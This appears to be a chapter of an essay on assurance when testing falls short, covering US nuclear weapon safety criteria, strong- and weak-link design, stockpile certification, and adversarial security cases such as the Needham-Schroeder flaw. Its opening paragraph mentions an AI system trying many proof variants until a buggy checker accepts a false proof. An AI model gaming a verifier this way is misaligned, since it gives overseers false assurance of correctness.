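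This was a failure of proof, but it does not show that Anthropic's proof is wrong. It matters most when the author of a proof might exploit the checker. Fonseca and colleagues warned in 2017 that it becomes even more important for verification tools to be correct if the programmer is an adversary. An AI system that tries millions of variations until the checker accepts one could find such a bug by chance, without intending to deceive. Checking the proof with a second, independently written checker helps, because a false proof then has to pass both.

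## How can a nuclear weapon be shown safe to one in a billion?

Since 1968 the United States has required that a nuclear weapon in ordinary storage and handling have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of going off by accident during its lifetime. Nobody could demonstrate this by storing weapons and waiting, and there is no proof of it like the one for the seL4 kernel. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming and firing systems of US weapons, therefore changed the design so that they had less to demonstrate.

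The two halves of the always/never requirement conflict because switches that prevent accidental firing can also prevent intended firing. To satisfy "never", a designer puts switches between the crew's controls and the detonators, and every switch must close before a firing signal can pass. But any switch can jam. If an extra switch fails to close once in 1,000 attempts, about one in 1,000 weapons that would otherwise have worked will be duds. Adding a second route around the switch could restore that reliability, but a stray current could then take the second route too.

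The armed services often cared more about "always". In the late 1950s Sandia proposed adding switches to missile warheads that would close only when they sensed the acceleration of flight. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Sandia's managers weakened their case by calling the devices "goofproofers". Air Force officers told them that the service had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

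These switches mattered more than earlier ones because, from the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear core into the weapon and relied on switches and wiring to keep it safe. Before that, crews kept the core outside the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, sometimes in flight. A bomb without its core cannot cause a nuclear explosion, whatever happens to it. But inserting the core took time, and nobody could do it inside a missile in flight.

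### Goldsboro

Officials were confident in the sealed weapons. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that an officer briefing President Eisenhower in 1958 said the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero".

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had a yield of about four megatons, more than 200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The breakup pulled out the pins that kept one bomb's generator from starting, as a deliberate release would have done. The bomb's parachute opened, its batteries came on, and it went through most of its normal arming sequence. It did not explode because a switch that the crew controlled was still set to "safe".

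Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in 1969. He counted four safety mechanisms on that bomb and found that the accident had defeated three of them, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". That switch was not very dependable. Crews had flown with it on because of short circuits or human error.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started, and the bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also wrecked the switch's electrical contacts. An accident could therefore turn the same kind of switch that had prevented the first bomb from detonating.

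Goldsboro would count as two passes in a list of test results, but it gave engineers good reason to lose confidence because they could see how narrowly the first bomb had passed. It also exposed a general weakness in switches that sense flight, because a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one that a crew drops on purpose.

### The Walske criteria

By the mid-1960s, a typical warhead specification limited the chance of a premature detonation to one in a million, but it was unclear whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how this ambiguity worried Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic weapons. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the chance that one of them would detonate prematurely could be as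 high as one in 100. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million per accident.

Walske kept that figure for accidents and set a limit of one in a billion per weapon for everyday conditions. Across 10,000 weapons, this gave a national risk of one in 100,000, which seemed politically acceptable. He issued both limits on 14 March 1968, and the Defense Department sent a third rule separately on 3 April.

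| Situation | Maximum chance of a nuclear detonation | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environment | 1 in 10^9 | Weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environment | 1 in 10^6 | Accident or exposure |
| The high explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in 10^6 | Detonation of the explosive |

The first two limits apply before launch or, for a bomb, before the crew sends the first arming signal. They cover malfunctions in the weapon's components but not a person deliberately sending the right signals. A normal environment is one in which the weapon must remain fully reliable, such as routine transport. An abnormal environment is an accident, such as a fire, crash or lightning strike, in which the weapon must stay safe but need not work. Designers could therefore let the weapon break in an accident, as long as it stayed safe.

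The third rule, known as one-point safety, concerns the ordinary explosive around the nuclear core, which in normal use squeezes the core evenly. A bullet or a fall might set off the explosive at a single point, and the rule limits the chance that the resulting uneven squeeze would produce a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. Under the older wording, a design could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear yield from one particular point and still seem to qualify, because an accident had perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the explosive there. Stevens distrusted multiplying the two chances because the result left out the error in each estimate. The newer wording, "any one point", removed the chance of the accident from the calculation, so the limit has to hold even at the worst point.

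Walske's figures came from judgements about how much risk the country would accept, and such judgements varied widely. An earlier Defense Department study had assumed that Americans would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. Weaver reports that the study recommended limiting the yearly risk to one in 125 for atomic bombs and one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs. At the limit for atomic bombs, the chance of an accidental explosion within 30 years would be about one in five.

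In the letter that set the stricter limits, Walske wrote that he did not expect them to increase development times or costs. That could be true only if existing designs already met the limits, and nobody had a way to check whether they did.

### What crashes and tests could show

Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, count 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. By the 3/n rule, this record shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a detonation was below about 9% per accident. The limit for sealed weapons is higher, because some of the early accidents involved bombs whose cores were not inside them.

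To support a figure of one in a million in the same way, engineers would have to put about 3 million weapons through accidents without a failure. For one in a billion, they would have to follow 3 billion weapons through their whole lives. The United States has never had more than a few tens of thousands of weapons.

Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, gives a lower estimate of how many parts must be tested to show a failure rate of one in a million, "tens or hundreds of thousands". He does not explain this estimate. With 500,000 trials and no failures, an engineer could be only about 39% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million. The lower estimate makes no practical difference, since Wolfgang notes that even this many parts is more than factories would ever make for the weapons.

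Donnell (2011) writes more bluntly in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that "[i]t is impossible to test-in safety." Testing weapons to destruction is extremely expensive, and engineers lack facilities to reproduce some of the conditions. Donnell's most important reason is that nobody knows the full range of possible accidents, so no number of destructive tests would be enough.

In 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing the weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Even a crude list of possible accidents soon becomes unmanageable. If fire, crushing, impact, lightning and immersion can happen in any order, each at one of three levels of severity, there are 29,160 sequences to test. The 3/n rule also requires a fair sample of future plane crashes, which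 nobody could draw.

### Burned circuit boards

Engineers had hoped calculation could replace the tests they could not run. They listed the ways parts might fail, assigned each a probability and combined the results. But they had based many of the probabilities on assumptions nobody had checked. They assumed, for instance, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to the metal frame would make the weapon a dud.

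In 1968 Sandia set up a nuclear safety department under Stevens, and its staff began subjecting components to fires, crushing and electrical faults. They found that the plastic in circuit boards, an insulator when cool, chars in a fire and conducts electricity. A fire could therefore connect wires that were separate on the circuit diagram. The short circuit would not necessarily disable the weapon, because it could cause further damage and create new faults.

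In one simulated fault, a high current charred a board from the W72, a warhead for the Walleye glide bomb, and spattered metal across it. In response, Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the weapons already built, of which there were about five. Engineers then added fuses to prevent such currents.

Sandia's staff collected charred boards, wires and switches in what became known as the "burned board room" and showed them to managers and visiting officials. Some defence officials were furious. According to the National Security Archive's account of Stevens's history, they saw the display as a challenge to how they were managing the stockpile.

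The experiments also undermined the calculations. Stevens had seen contractors claim probabilities of one in ten billion or less with no data that could support them. To find out how hard an honest calculation would be, his staff tried to trace every way faults could create an unsafe connection in a fairly simple circuit. They disguised the circuit as the wiring of an electric stove so that an outside contractor could work on it without secrecy rules. Preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer suggested there were far too many paths to consider.

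In 1972 the Army presented its figures for the Safeguard antimissile system to Walske, who asked whether anyone could support even the accident estimate. When nobody else answered, Stevens told him that Sandia's research suggested the hardware would behave unpredictably. The chairman of the Army's safety committee then pointed out that his committee used only qualitative standards and did not recognise the numerical ones, and Stevens recalls that Walske grimaced.

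A mid-1970s review of the stockpile could not establish how unsafe a given weapon was. According to the National Security Archive's summary of a later Sandia history, senior officials thought it acceptable to respond with more studies and gradual improvements, since no weapon had ever detonated by accident. They were treating that record as evidence of safety, although it was consistent with a risk thousands of times above Walske's limit.

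### A weapon that fails predictably

Stevens wanted designers to put the safety hardware on a table, state how each part would behave in an accident, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. He did not want the new approach to depend on probabilities. His staff began asking whether a weapon would behave in a fire as they had predicted, instead of asking how it would behave.

The main ideas of what Sandia now calls Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety were in place by 1970. It resembles the reference monitor that the Air Force's computer security panel proposed two years later, because it makes safety depend on a few parts that engineers can examine closely. The rest of the weapon can then behave unpredictably without causing a nuclear detonation.

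The designers first identify the parts that are essential for a detonation, such as the detonators and the circuits that fire them. They then enclose these parts in a barrier that keeps out electricity and other dangerous forms of energy, a principle called isolation. Circuit boards outside the barrier can char and short-circuit in any pattern, so the designers don't have to predict which wires will touch.

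Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe but useless. The barrier therefore needs a gate that opens when the crew intends to fire. This gate is a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks the route through the barrier until it receives the right signal.

That signal has to be unlike anything an accident could produce, a principle the designers call incompatibility. Many older safety switches responded to a steady 28 volts, the ordinary supply on a bomber, so one misplaced wire could close them. A strong link responds only to a coded pattern, often a sequence of 24 events of two kinds, which allows 2^24, or about 17 million, possible patterns. Most strong links also lock after a wrong input, so electrical noise has only one chance to match the code. Noise doesn't produce every pattern with equal probability, so engineers also check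 that natural sources are unlikely to produce each pattern they use.

A modern weapon typically has two strong links with different patterns. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a person has to enter the first pattern, because the weapon does not store it. The second usually comes from a system that checks whether the weapon is following its expected path. A bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft, as at Goldsboro, might satisfy the second strong link, but it cannot supply the first pattern.

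A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier or strong link. The designers therefore use a third principle, inoperability, and include an essential part, called a weak link, that will fail first. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores the energy for firing the detonators, which they build from materials with a low melting point. Once it has melted, the weapon cannot fire even if the strong links fail later. Wolfgang compares this to putting an ice cream bar and a steel padlock in the same fire. Engineers do not need to know how hot the fire will get, only that the weak link will fail before the strong links do.

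This argument works only if the fire heats both parts alike. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first strong-link designs the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could defeat the strong link before the capacitor failed. A weak link that responds to heat also does not help in a purely electrical accident. If a power line falls on a weapon, the capacitor may survive, and the strong links have to keep the current out.

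Later designers found other gaps. High voltage could jump across the electrical contacts in an early strong link, so they developed one that passed energy magnetically. The cables to the detonators also had to cross the barrier, and current that reached an exposed cable would bypass a strong link further back. One solution was to put a strong link at the detonator, where it keeps a small explosive pellet out of line until it receives the right signal.

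### Multiplying the barriers

The fourth principle, independence, connects the hardware to Walske's numbers. Engineers cannot verify that a single barrier meets one in a million, so they combine barriers that they believe fail no more than once in 1,000 accidents. If the failures are independent, the chance that two barriers fail in the same accident is at most 10^−3 × 10^−3, or one in a million. A third such barrier lowers the chance to one in a billion. Donnell writes that a weapon needs at least three safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. All three should be intact in everyday storage, but an accident may destroy the third.

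Engineers could test two barriers separately with about 3,000 failure-free trials each, but would need about 3 million to test directly for a one-in-a-million failure rate.

Even 3,000 destructive tests is a lot for a device that people assemble by hand, sometimes under a microscope. Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that the government's Kansas City plant had built its 1,000th strong link for the W76-1, a submarine missile warhead. If engineers had tested all 1,000 under severe accident conditions without a failure, they would have established an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 330.

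Engineers can learn more from each test by measuring how and when a part fails. Suppose 30 weak links all fail within ten degrees of 250°C and 30 strong links all survive to 600°C. This is much better evidence than 30 results recorded only as passes, because melting points depend on the material and vary little from one sample to the next. These tests would still miss a part made from the wrong material, or a fire that reached the strong link first.

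The assumption of independence is harder to support. Suppose each barrier fails once in 1,000 accidents, but 1% of those failures have a cause that defeats both barriers. Shared causes then defeat both barriers in 0.01 × 10^−3, or 10^−5, of accidents. The remaining failures coincide by chance at a rate of (0.99 × 10^−3)^2, or about 10^−6. The total is about 1.1 × 10^−5, eleven times Walske's limit. A third barrier would hardly help if the shared causes defeated it too, because the risk would stay near 10^−5, 10,000 times the limit for normal conditions.

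Testing the barriers separately cannot reveal this problem, because a shared failure appears only when both barriers face the same accident. To show by trials alone that shared failures happen less than once in a million accidents, engineers would need 3 million joint tests, as many as if they had not divided the problem.

Designers therefore have to base their argument for independence on the weapon's design. They use two different kinds of strong link, so that a flaw in one is less likely to affect the other. Ideally each strong link would also have its own weak link and pass energy in a different way, but Plummer and Greenwood admit that designers do not always achieve this, partly because the weapon has too little room. Weaver adds that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

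The resulting figure is conditional, like a security reduction in cryptography. The weapon meets the limit if the barriers are as good as the engineers believe and fail independently. Stevens's complaint about multiplying estimates applies here too, because if each of the two barriers is ten times more likely to fail than the engineers think, both failing together is a hundred times more likely. He had wanted an approach that did not depend on probabilistic arguments, and the physical case for a weak link largely does not. But Walske's limits are probabilities, so engineers still have to multiply estimates to show that a weapon meets them.

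### What the tests are for

Engineers at the weapons laboratories still test extensively. They use computers to simulate the mechanical, thermal and electrical effects of many accidents, then run physical tests to calibrate the simulations and check their predictions. Weaver notes that the physical tests also provide information about complex accidents that no model can represent accurately.

Physical tests are the main evidence for the claims about each barrier, such as how much heat a strong link can withstand and whether the weak link fails first. A test result that contradicted a prediction would be a serious warning, because the safety argument depends on knowing how these parts behave.

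But engineers cannot use a destructive test to certify the particular weapon that goes into service, because the test ruins the part. Donnell explains that they therefore control the manufacture of safety-critical parts closely, with extra checks on materials and any design change. They also take samples from the stockpile throughout a weapon's life and test some to destruction, to find out whether parts that have aged for decades still fail in the right order.

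## What in nuclear weapons assurance still rests on judgement?

Engineers can study fires and crashes by experiment, because these do not adapt to a weapon's defences. Sandia reported in August 2026 that it had used rockets to drive a truck loaded with mock nuclear weapons into a barrier, in the last full-scale crash test of the next US weapons transporter. Sandia will use the data to build a computer model of many other crashes, according to *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026). Thieves are harder to model, because they can study the truck and its guards before deciding when and how to attack.

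US policy treats the risk of accidents separately from the risks posed by people. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) calls for "positive measures" to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, to prevent deliberate or inadvertent arming and launch, and to keep weapons secure. It sets numerical limits only for accidental detonations. There is no published limit for theft comparable to the one-in-a-billion limit that Walske set for accidents.

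Security at nuclear weapons sites still rests partly on judgement, and one reason is that the probability of an attack is hard to estimate. The National Academies recognised this difficulty and advised the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, not to rely on such probabilities to improve security. Elise Rowan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes this in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015).

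### Locks, people and guards

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Crews of bombers and missile submarines also need a code from outside, which they receive only after the president authorises an attack. The Department of Defense says some weapons lack some of these controls.

Engineers can justify trust in coded locks with evidence similar to that for ciphers and strong links. They can calculate the chance of guessing a random code, and specialists can look for weaknesses in the hardware. The military also studies how malfunctions, mistakes and malicious acts might lead to an unauthorised launch. But Rowan found no public account of how officials use the results or what standards they apply. Outsiders are in the position cryptographers were in with Skipjack before the NSA published it.

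The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. As with a pair of strong links, the protection depends on the two failing independently, but colleagues who share a commander and a workplace are not fully independent.

In 2007 Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Rowan writes that crews at both bases broke protocol throughout, and that the weapons were unguarded and unaccounted for over 36 hours. Several people had a chance to catch the mistake and missed it. If the aircraft had crashed, its crew would not have known to start the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons.

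Officials check people's backgrounds, health and qualifications and interview them before they can work with the weapons, and supervisors keep evaluating them afterwards. Removals can be counted, but nobody knows what share of untrustworthy people this screening catches, because there is no count of those it misses. Cryptographers have the same difficulty estimating how many flaws people miss when they try to break a system.

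The best evidence of how well guards can protect a site comes from mock attacks, which the military combines with engineering assessments. Mock attacks test guards against opponents who think, but they work only if the guards don't know the plans in advance. In 2003, guards at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores weapons-grade uranium, defeated all four mock attacks in a test, although computer modelling had predicted that they would lose some. The Energy Department's inspector general reported the next year that guard supervisors had seen simulations of the attacks beforehand. In 2012, three peace activists, one of them 82 years old, reached the wall of the plant's uranium store.

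### Certifying weapons without exploding them

Officials also have to show that the weapons would work. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count, the last in September 1992. Since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), it has relied on a programme called stockpile stewardship.

The programme starts with surveillance of stored weapons. For decades the usual plan was to withdraw about 11 weapons of each type every year, take them apart and test the components. Crews also flew some with sensors in place of the nuclear material. If 10% of a type have a defect, the chance of drawing at least one defective weapon in two years, from a sample of 22, is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. If only 1% have the defect, the chance is about 20%.

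Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, said in 2026 that it conducts "more than a thousand" non-explosive tests on the stockpile a year, according to the Russian state agency TASS. Between the start of the moratorium and May 2024, the laboratories also carried out 34 subcritical experiments, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists use the results, along with data from old nuclear tests, to build and check computer models of an explosion. A model that matches an old test gives little new assurance if its builders adjusted it to match that test.

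The laboratories decide whether a weapon's margin is large enough by comparing it with their uncertainty. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb called the primary has to release enough energy to set off a second stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second stage needs 7 units of energy and the models predict that the primary will release 10. The margin, M, is 3. If the prediction could be wrong by 1 unit and the requirement by 0.5, the total uncertainty, U, is 1.5, so M/U is 2. A ratio above 1 means the weapon should still work even if both errors reduce the margin by their full amount.

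Engineers have to use judgement even in this simple calculation. If they treat the two errors as independent, they can combine them as √(1² + 0.5²), which is about 1.1, and the ratio rises to 2.7. If they have overlooked an effect of ageing that adds another 2 units of uncertainty, U should be 3.5 and the true ratio is below 0.9. They would still report a ratio of 2 or more, because they can include only the uncertainties they know about.

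Outside reviewers have generally approved of this method but criticised how the laboratories used it. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the laboratories had not agreed on how to define and calculate margins and uncertainties. In 2008, a National Research Council committee called the method sound and valuable, but said it still depended on expert judgement. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had made the deployed warheads harder to certify.

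Each year the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces send their assessments of the stockpile to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defence. By law, the directors must have teams of experts challenge their conclusions, and must say whether they need a nuclear test to resolve any problem. No formula can turn thousands of test results into an assessment, so the directors and the commander must use judgement. Rowan points out that the organisations assessing the weapons have a conflict of interest, because they also build, maintain and deploy them.

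### Would another nuclear test help?

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions for the time being (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*). Admiral Richard Correll backs the latest yearly certification (Navy Times, 2026, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*). In May 2026 Wright said explosive tests were unnecessary, though he and Williams acknowledged that the president could choose them for other reasons (Salem, 2026, *Wright*).

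The president's directive still stands. Kimball's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2026) cites an internal NNSA plan to carry it out before the end of 2028. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026) said it was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. Nine days later, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) still described a return to nuclear testing as a threat.

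One more test explosion would provide very little statistical evidence of reliability. If a single weapon works, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of its type are duds. The 1,054 earlier tests covered too many designs and purposes to establish a failure rate for each design. They were useful mainly because they showed scientists where their understanding of the physics was wrong.

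### The experiments of 1960

The United States had also stopped nuclear testing from October 1958 until 1961. During this pause, Los Alamos discovered that weapons already in service might not be one-point safe (Thorn and Westervelt, *Hydronuclear Experiments*, 1987).

Designers of the new, smaller primaries of the late 1950s relied on nuclear tests to check this, because their computers and models were too crude to predict it. Los Alamos carried out 29 tests on such designs between 1955 and 1957, and more than a third of them were for safety.

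In June 1959 two of the laboratory's designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported on a new analysis of puzzling results from these tests. A weapon's safety seemed to depend critically on where the explosive started to detonate, so a design could pass a test at one point and still be dangerous at another. This cast doubt on the safety of four types of weapon that had entered service in 1958. The military stopped production of some weapons and severely restricted how crews could handle them.

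Los Alamos could not settle the matter with a nuclear test during the moratorium, so it proposed setting off the explosive around a core with far too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. It would then repeat the experiment with slightly more material each time and measure the response. President Eisenhower approved, and officials decided that this did not count as a nuclear weapon test. The first experiment was on 12 January 1960. By 1 April the laboratory had answered the most urgent questions, and no experiment had released more nuclear energy than the energy in about a thousandth of a pound of explosive.

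The results showed that some designs needed to change. For one weapon in service, Los Alamos happened to have tested a safer version at full yield before the moratorium, so it could modify the stockpile with confidence. For another, still awaiting production, it could specify a safe version but did not know its yield, so that weapon had to wait until nuclear testing resumed.

In 1966 a B-52 carrying the modified weapon crashed near Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive detonated on impact and scattered plutonium but produced no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt write that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the modification. If the modified weapon's chance of such an explosion was one in a million, the limit set later, the original weapon's chance would have been above one in 1,000.

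In this case, calculations raised the doubt and experiments resolved it. Los Alamos conducted just 35 of these experiments. If each had recorded simply a pass or a fail, 35 passes would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 8%. The scientists could conclude much more because they measured how the nuclear reaction grew as they added material, then used physics to work out how the full weapon would behave.

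Thorn and Westervelt, whose laboratory had an interest in testing, concluded that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble under a test ban. Their example supports this most clearly for new designs, because the weapons in doubt had entered service just before testing stopped. Scientists have studied today's stockpile for decades, but the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts worry new warhead designs could lead to demands for explosive tests.

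### The Drell panel

By 1990 computers could model the detonation of a weapon's explosive in three dimensions. That December a panel of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, reported to the House Armed Services Committee on the safety of US nuclear weapons. It said the new calculations had shown that some warheads carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than people had believed. Some of the confidence in one-point safety had again been misplaced, 30 years after the Los Alamos experiments.

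The panel also found that only slightly more than half of the stockpile had Sandia's modern safety design, with its strong and weak links, even though that design had first entered service in 1977. The United States had about 21,000 nuclear weapons in 1990, so roughly 10,000 still relied on older protection. The panel criticized the government for being slow to make these weapons safer when it knew how, but did not show that they were about to explode.

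Some of the delay came from choices about performance. Designers can use an explosive that is very unlikely to go off in a fire or crash, but it is heavier and bulkier than the usual kind. The Navy had chosen the usual kind for the warheads of its new Trident II missile, partly to preserve the missile's range, and the panel wanted the government to reconsider. No test can determine how much range is worth giving up for a safer warhead. The Department of Defense says that all of today's warheads meet the safety limits, but that not every type has every available safety feature.

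### When safeguards cause accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that organisations can defeat their own safeguards. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which accidents are inevitable in systems where parts can fail together in unexpected ways and failures spread quickly. Adding a safeguard to such a system creates new ways for things to go wrong, because the safeguard is another part that can fail.

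One of Sagan's examples is from the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at nearby bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought a war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

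Sagan later argued that adding guards can reduce security. If one guard in 1,000 is disloyal, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance. Whether the larger force is safer depends on how well the guards watch each other.

He also thought that military discipline and isolation could encourage people to hide safety problems to protect their organisation's reputation. Hiding problems would reduce safety and also weaken the evidence for it, because assessors can learn only from the mistakes that people report.

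Sagan's cases are good evidence that safeguards can interact dangerously. The theory's claim that an accident is inevitable is harder to assess because it includes no date, so any number of years without a disaster would be consistent with it. The same is true of the claim that only verified systems are secure.

Rowan is concerned that risk assessments handle human error badly. The yearly assessment accounts for human error when workers build and maintain a warhead, but may not do so for weapons deployed with the armed forces. Even where analysts include human error, their figures may rest on little evidence. Rowan quotes a published example in which an analyst estimated a one-in-a-million chance that a naval operator would press a power button too early, on the grounds that the operator was well trained.

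People can also make a system safer in ways that an assessment leaves out. In 1979 a training tape led US warning systems to show a massive Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. Neither led to a missile launch. Rowan notes that in some false alarms, officers violated protocol because they judged the warning false. An analyst who counts every departure from procedure as an error would treat those decisions as failures.

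### What the record can show

No country has ever had an accidental nuclear detonation. People who trust the safeguards see this as evidence that they work. A former Air Force chief of staff called the chance of an unauthorised missile launch "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". But former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and William Perry have stressed the role of luck in avoiding nuclear war.

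The record does rule out the most pessimistic views. If the United States had faced a 10% chance of an accidental detonation every year, it would have had only about one chance in 5,000 of getting through 80 years without one.

The record of no accidental nuclear detonations falls far short of showing that weapons meet Walske's limit for normal conditions. Published US stockpile sizes since 1945 add up to roughly a million weapon-years. By the 3/n rule, that many weapon-years without a detonation show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 3 in a million per weapon per year. Over 30 years in service, that upper bound comes to about one in 11,000 per weapon, or 90,000 times Walske's limit. The record is therefore consistent with a 3% chance each year of an accidental detonation in a stockpile of 10,000 weapons.

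Even these figures are optimistic, because they weight all weapon-years equally. Many early bombs were stored without their cores, and a weapon in a guarded bunker faces fewer dangers than one on a bomber in flight. Counting only detonations also gives a near miss like Goldsboro the same weight as an accident that left every barrier intact.

Nuclear weapons have become safer since the 1960s partly because there have been fewer accidents. In 1968, after several crashes, the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. This reduced the risk no matter how likely a given crash was to set off a bomb, so nobody had to estimate that likelihood to justify the change.

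## Is it the presence of an adversary that makes testing insufficient?

The presence of an adversary doesn't by itself determine whether testing is sufficient, since tests are sometimes enough despite an adversary and sometimes not enough without one. An adversary does make test results much harder to interpret.

### Satan's computer

The best argument that an adversary makes testing insufficient comes from *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson (not the author of the 1972 Air Force study) and his colleague Roger Needham. The paper contrasts two imaginary machines. Murphy's computer goes wrong by chance, while an opponent controls Satan's computer and makes it give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

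One of their examples is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that a machine could check it offline. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number on the same strip. A criminal with a card encoder put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Random damage to a strip would almost never turn one valid account number into another and leave the rest readable, so years of honest use might not have revealed the flaw.

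Experts can miss such flaws too. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published a method for two computers, Alice and Bob, to confirm each other's identity. Anyone can encrypt a message for Bob, but only Bob can read it. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted for him. Bob shows he can read the message by returning her number with one of his own, encrypted for Alice. She then returns his number, encrypted for him.

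Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found that a third party, Charlie, could impersonate Alice. Charlie waits until Alice starts a conversation with him, then re-encrypts her opening message for Bob and sends it on. Bob replies with a message that only Alice can read, so Charlie forwards it to her. She thinks it is Charlie's reply, extracts Bob's number and sends it to Charlie, who uses it to convince Bob that he is Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing two grandmasters at postal chess and passing each one's moves to the other. Including names in the messages fixes the flaw.

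Testers could have run the method a billion times between honest computers without seeing this failure. If a random error had garbled a message, the numbers would not have matched and the exchange would have stopped. Schneier (1999), in *Why Computers Are Insecure*, used the same contrast to distinguish safety engineers, who guard against random faults, from security engineers, who face an adversary forcing faults "at precisely the worst time and in precisely the worst way".

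Attackers also respond to incentives. *Schneier on Security* points out that people cannot control how often earthquakes and thunderstorms happen, and that the rewards for causing a failure have no effect on that rate. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* describes how students in Germany put considerable energy into breaking Sky TV's encryption in the early 1990s, because it had left them with no legal way to watch *Star Trek*. Any failure rate that Sky had measured beforehand would have been out of date.

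Even an attacker with no special insight has an advantage against a large system. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Ahmed, the attacker, can do 10,000 hours of testing a year and finds about 10 bugs. Brian, the defender, can do 100 million hours and finds about 100,000. Brian has done 10,000 times as much work but found only a tenth of the bugs, so the chance that he has found all 10 of Ahmed's is about one in 10 billion.

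Ahmed's advantage depends on the number of bugs. If the product had only 10 of them, he would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one in a year. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* therefore lists a small security-critical core as one solution for the defender, which was also the idea behind the reference monitor.

### Tests that people trust despite an adversary

Cryptographers trust hardness assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, because attempts to break them have failed, and those attempts are a form of testing. Nobody designed the factoring problem, so no design argument supports that trust. Part of cryptography therefore relies on testing, even though the field is full of adversaries.

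Insurers rely on tests of locks and safes, although burglars are adversaries too. US insurers set up what became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1894, and it has approved security products since 1913. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, an evaluator spends a fixed amount of effort looking for flaws, and the laboratory then approves the product, rejects it or asks for changes. In 2000, a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes. If the testers attack the lock roughly as burglars would, such a test can be good enough for an insurer, which can afford to pay for some burglaries.

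Such results go out of date. By 2010, burglars had better tools for "bumping" locks, which means opening them by striking a specially cut key. A modern angle grinder can open some bank vaults in much less than the ten minutes a laboratory certified them to withstand. Anderson reports that laboratories in some countries, such as Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, while American laboratories seem reluctant to.

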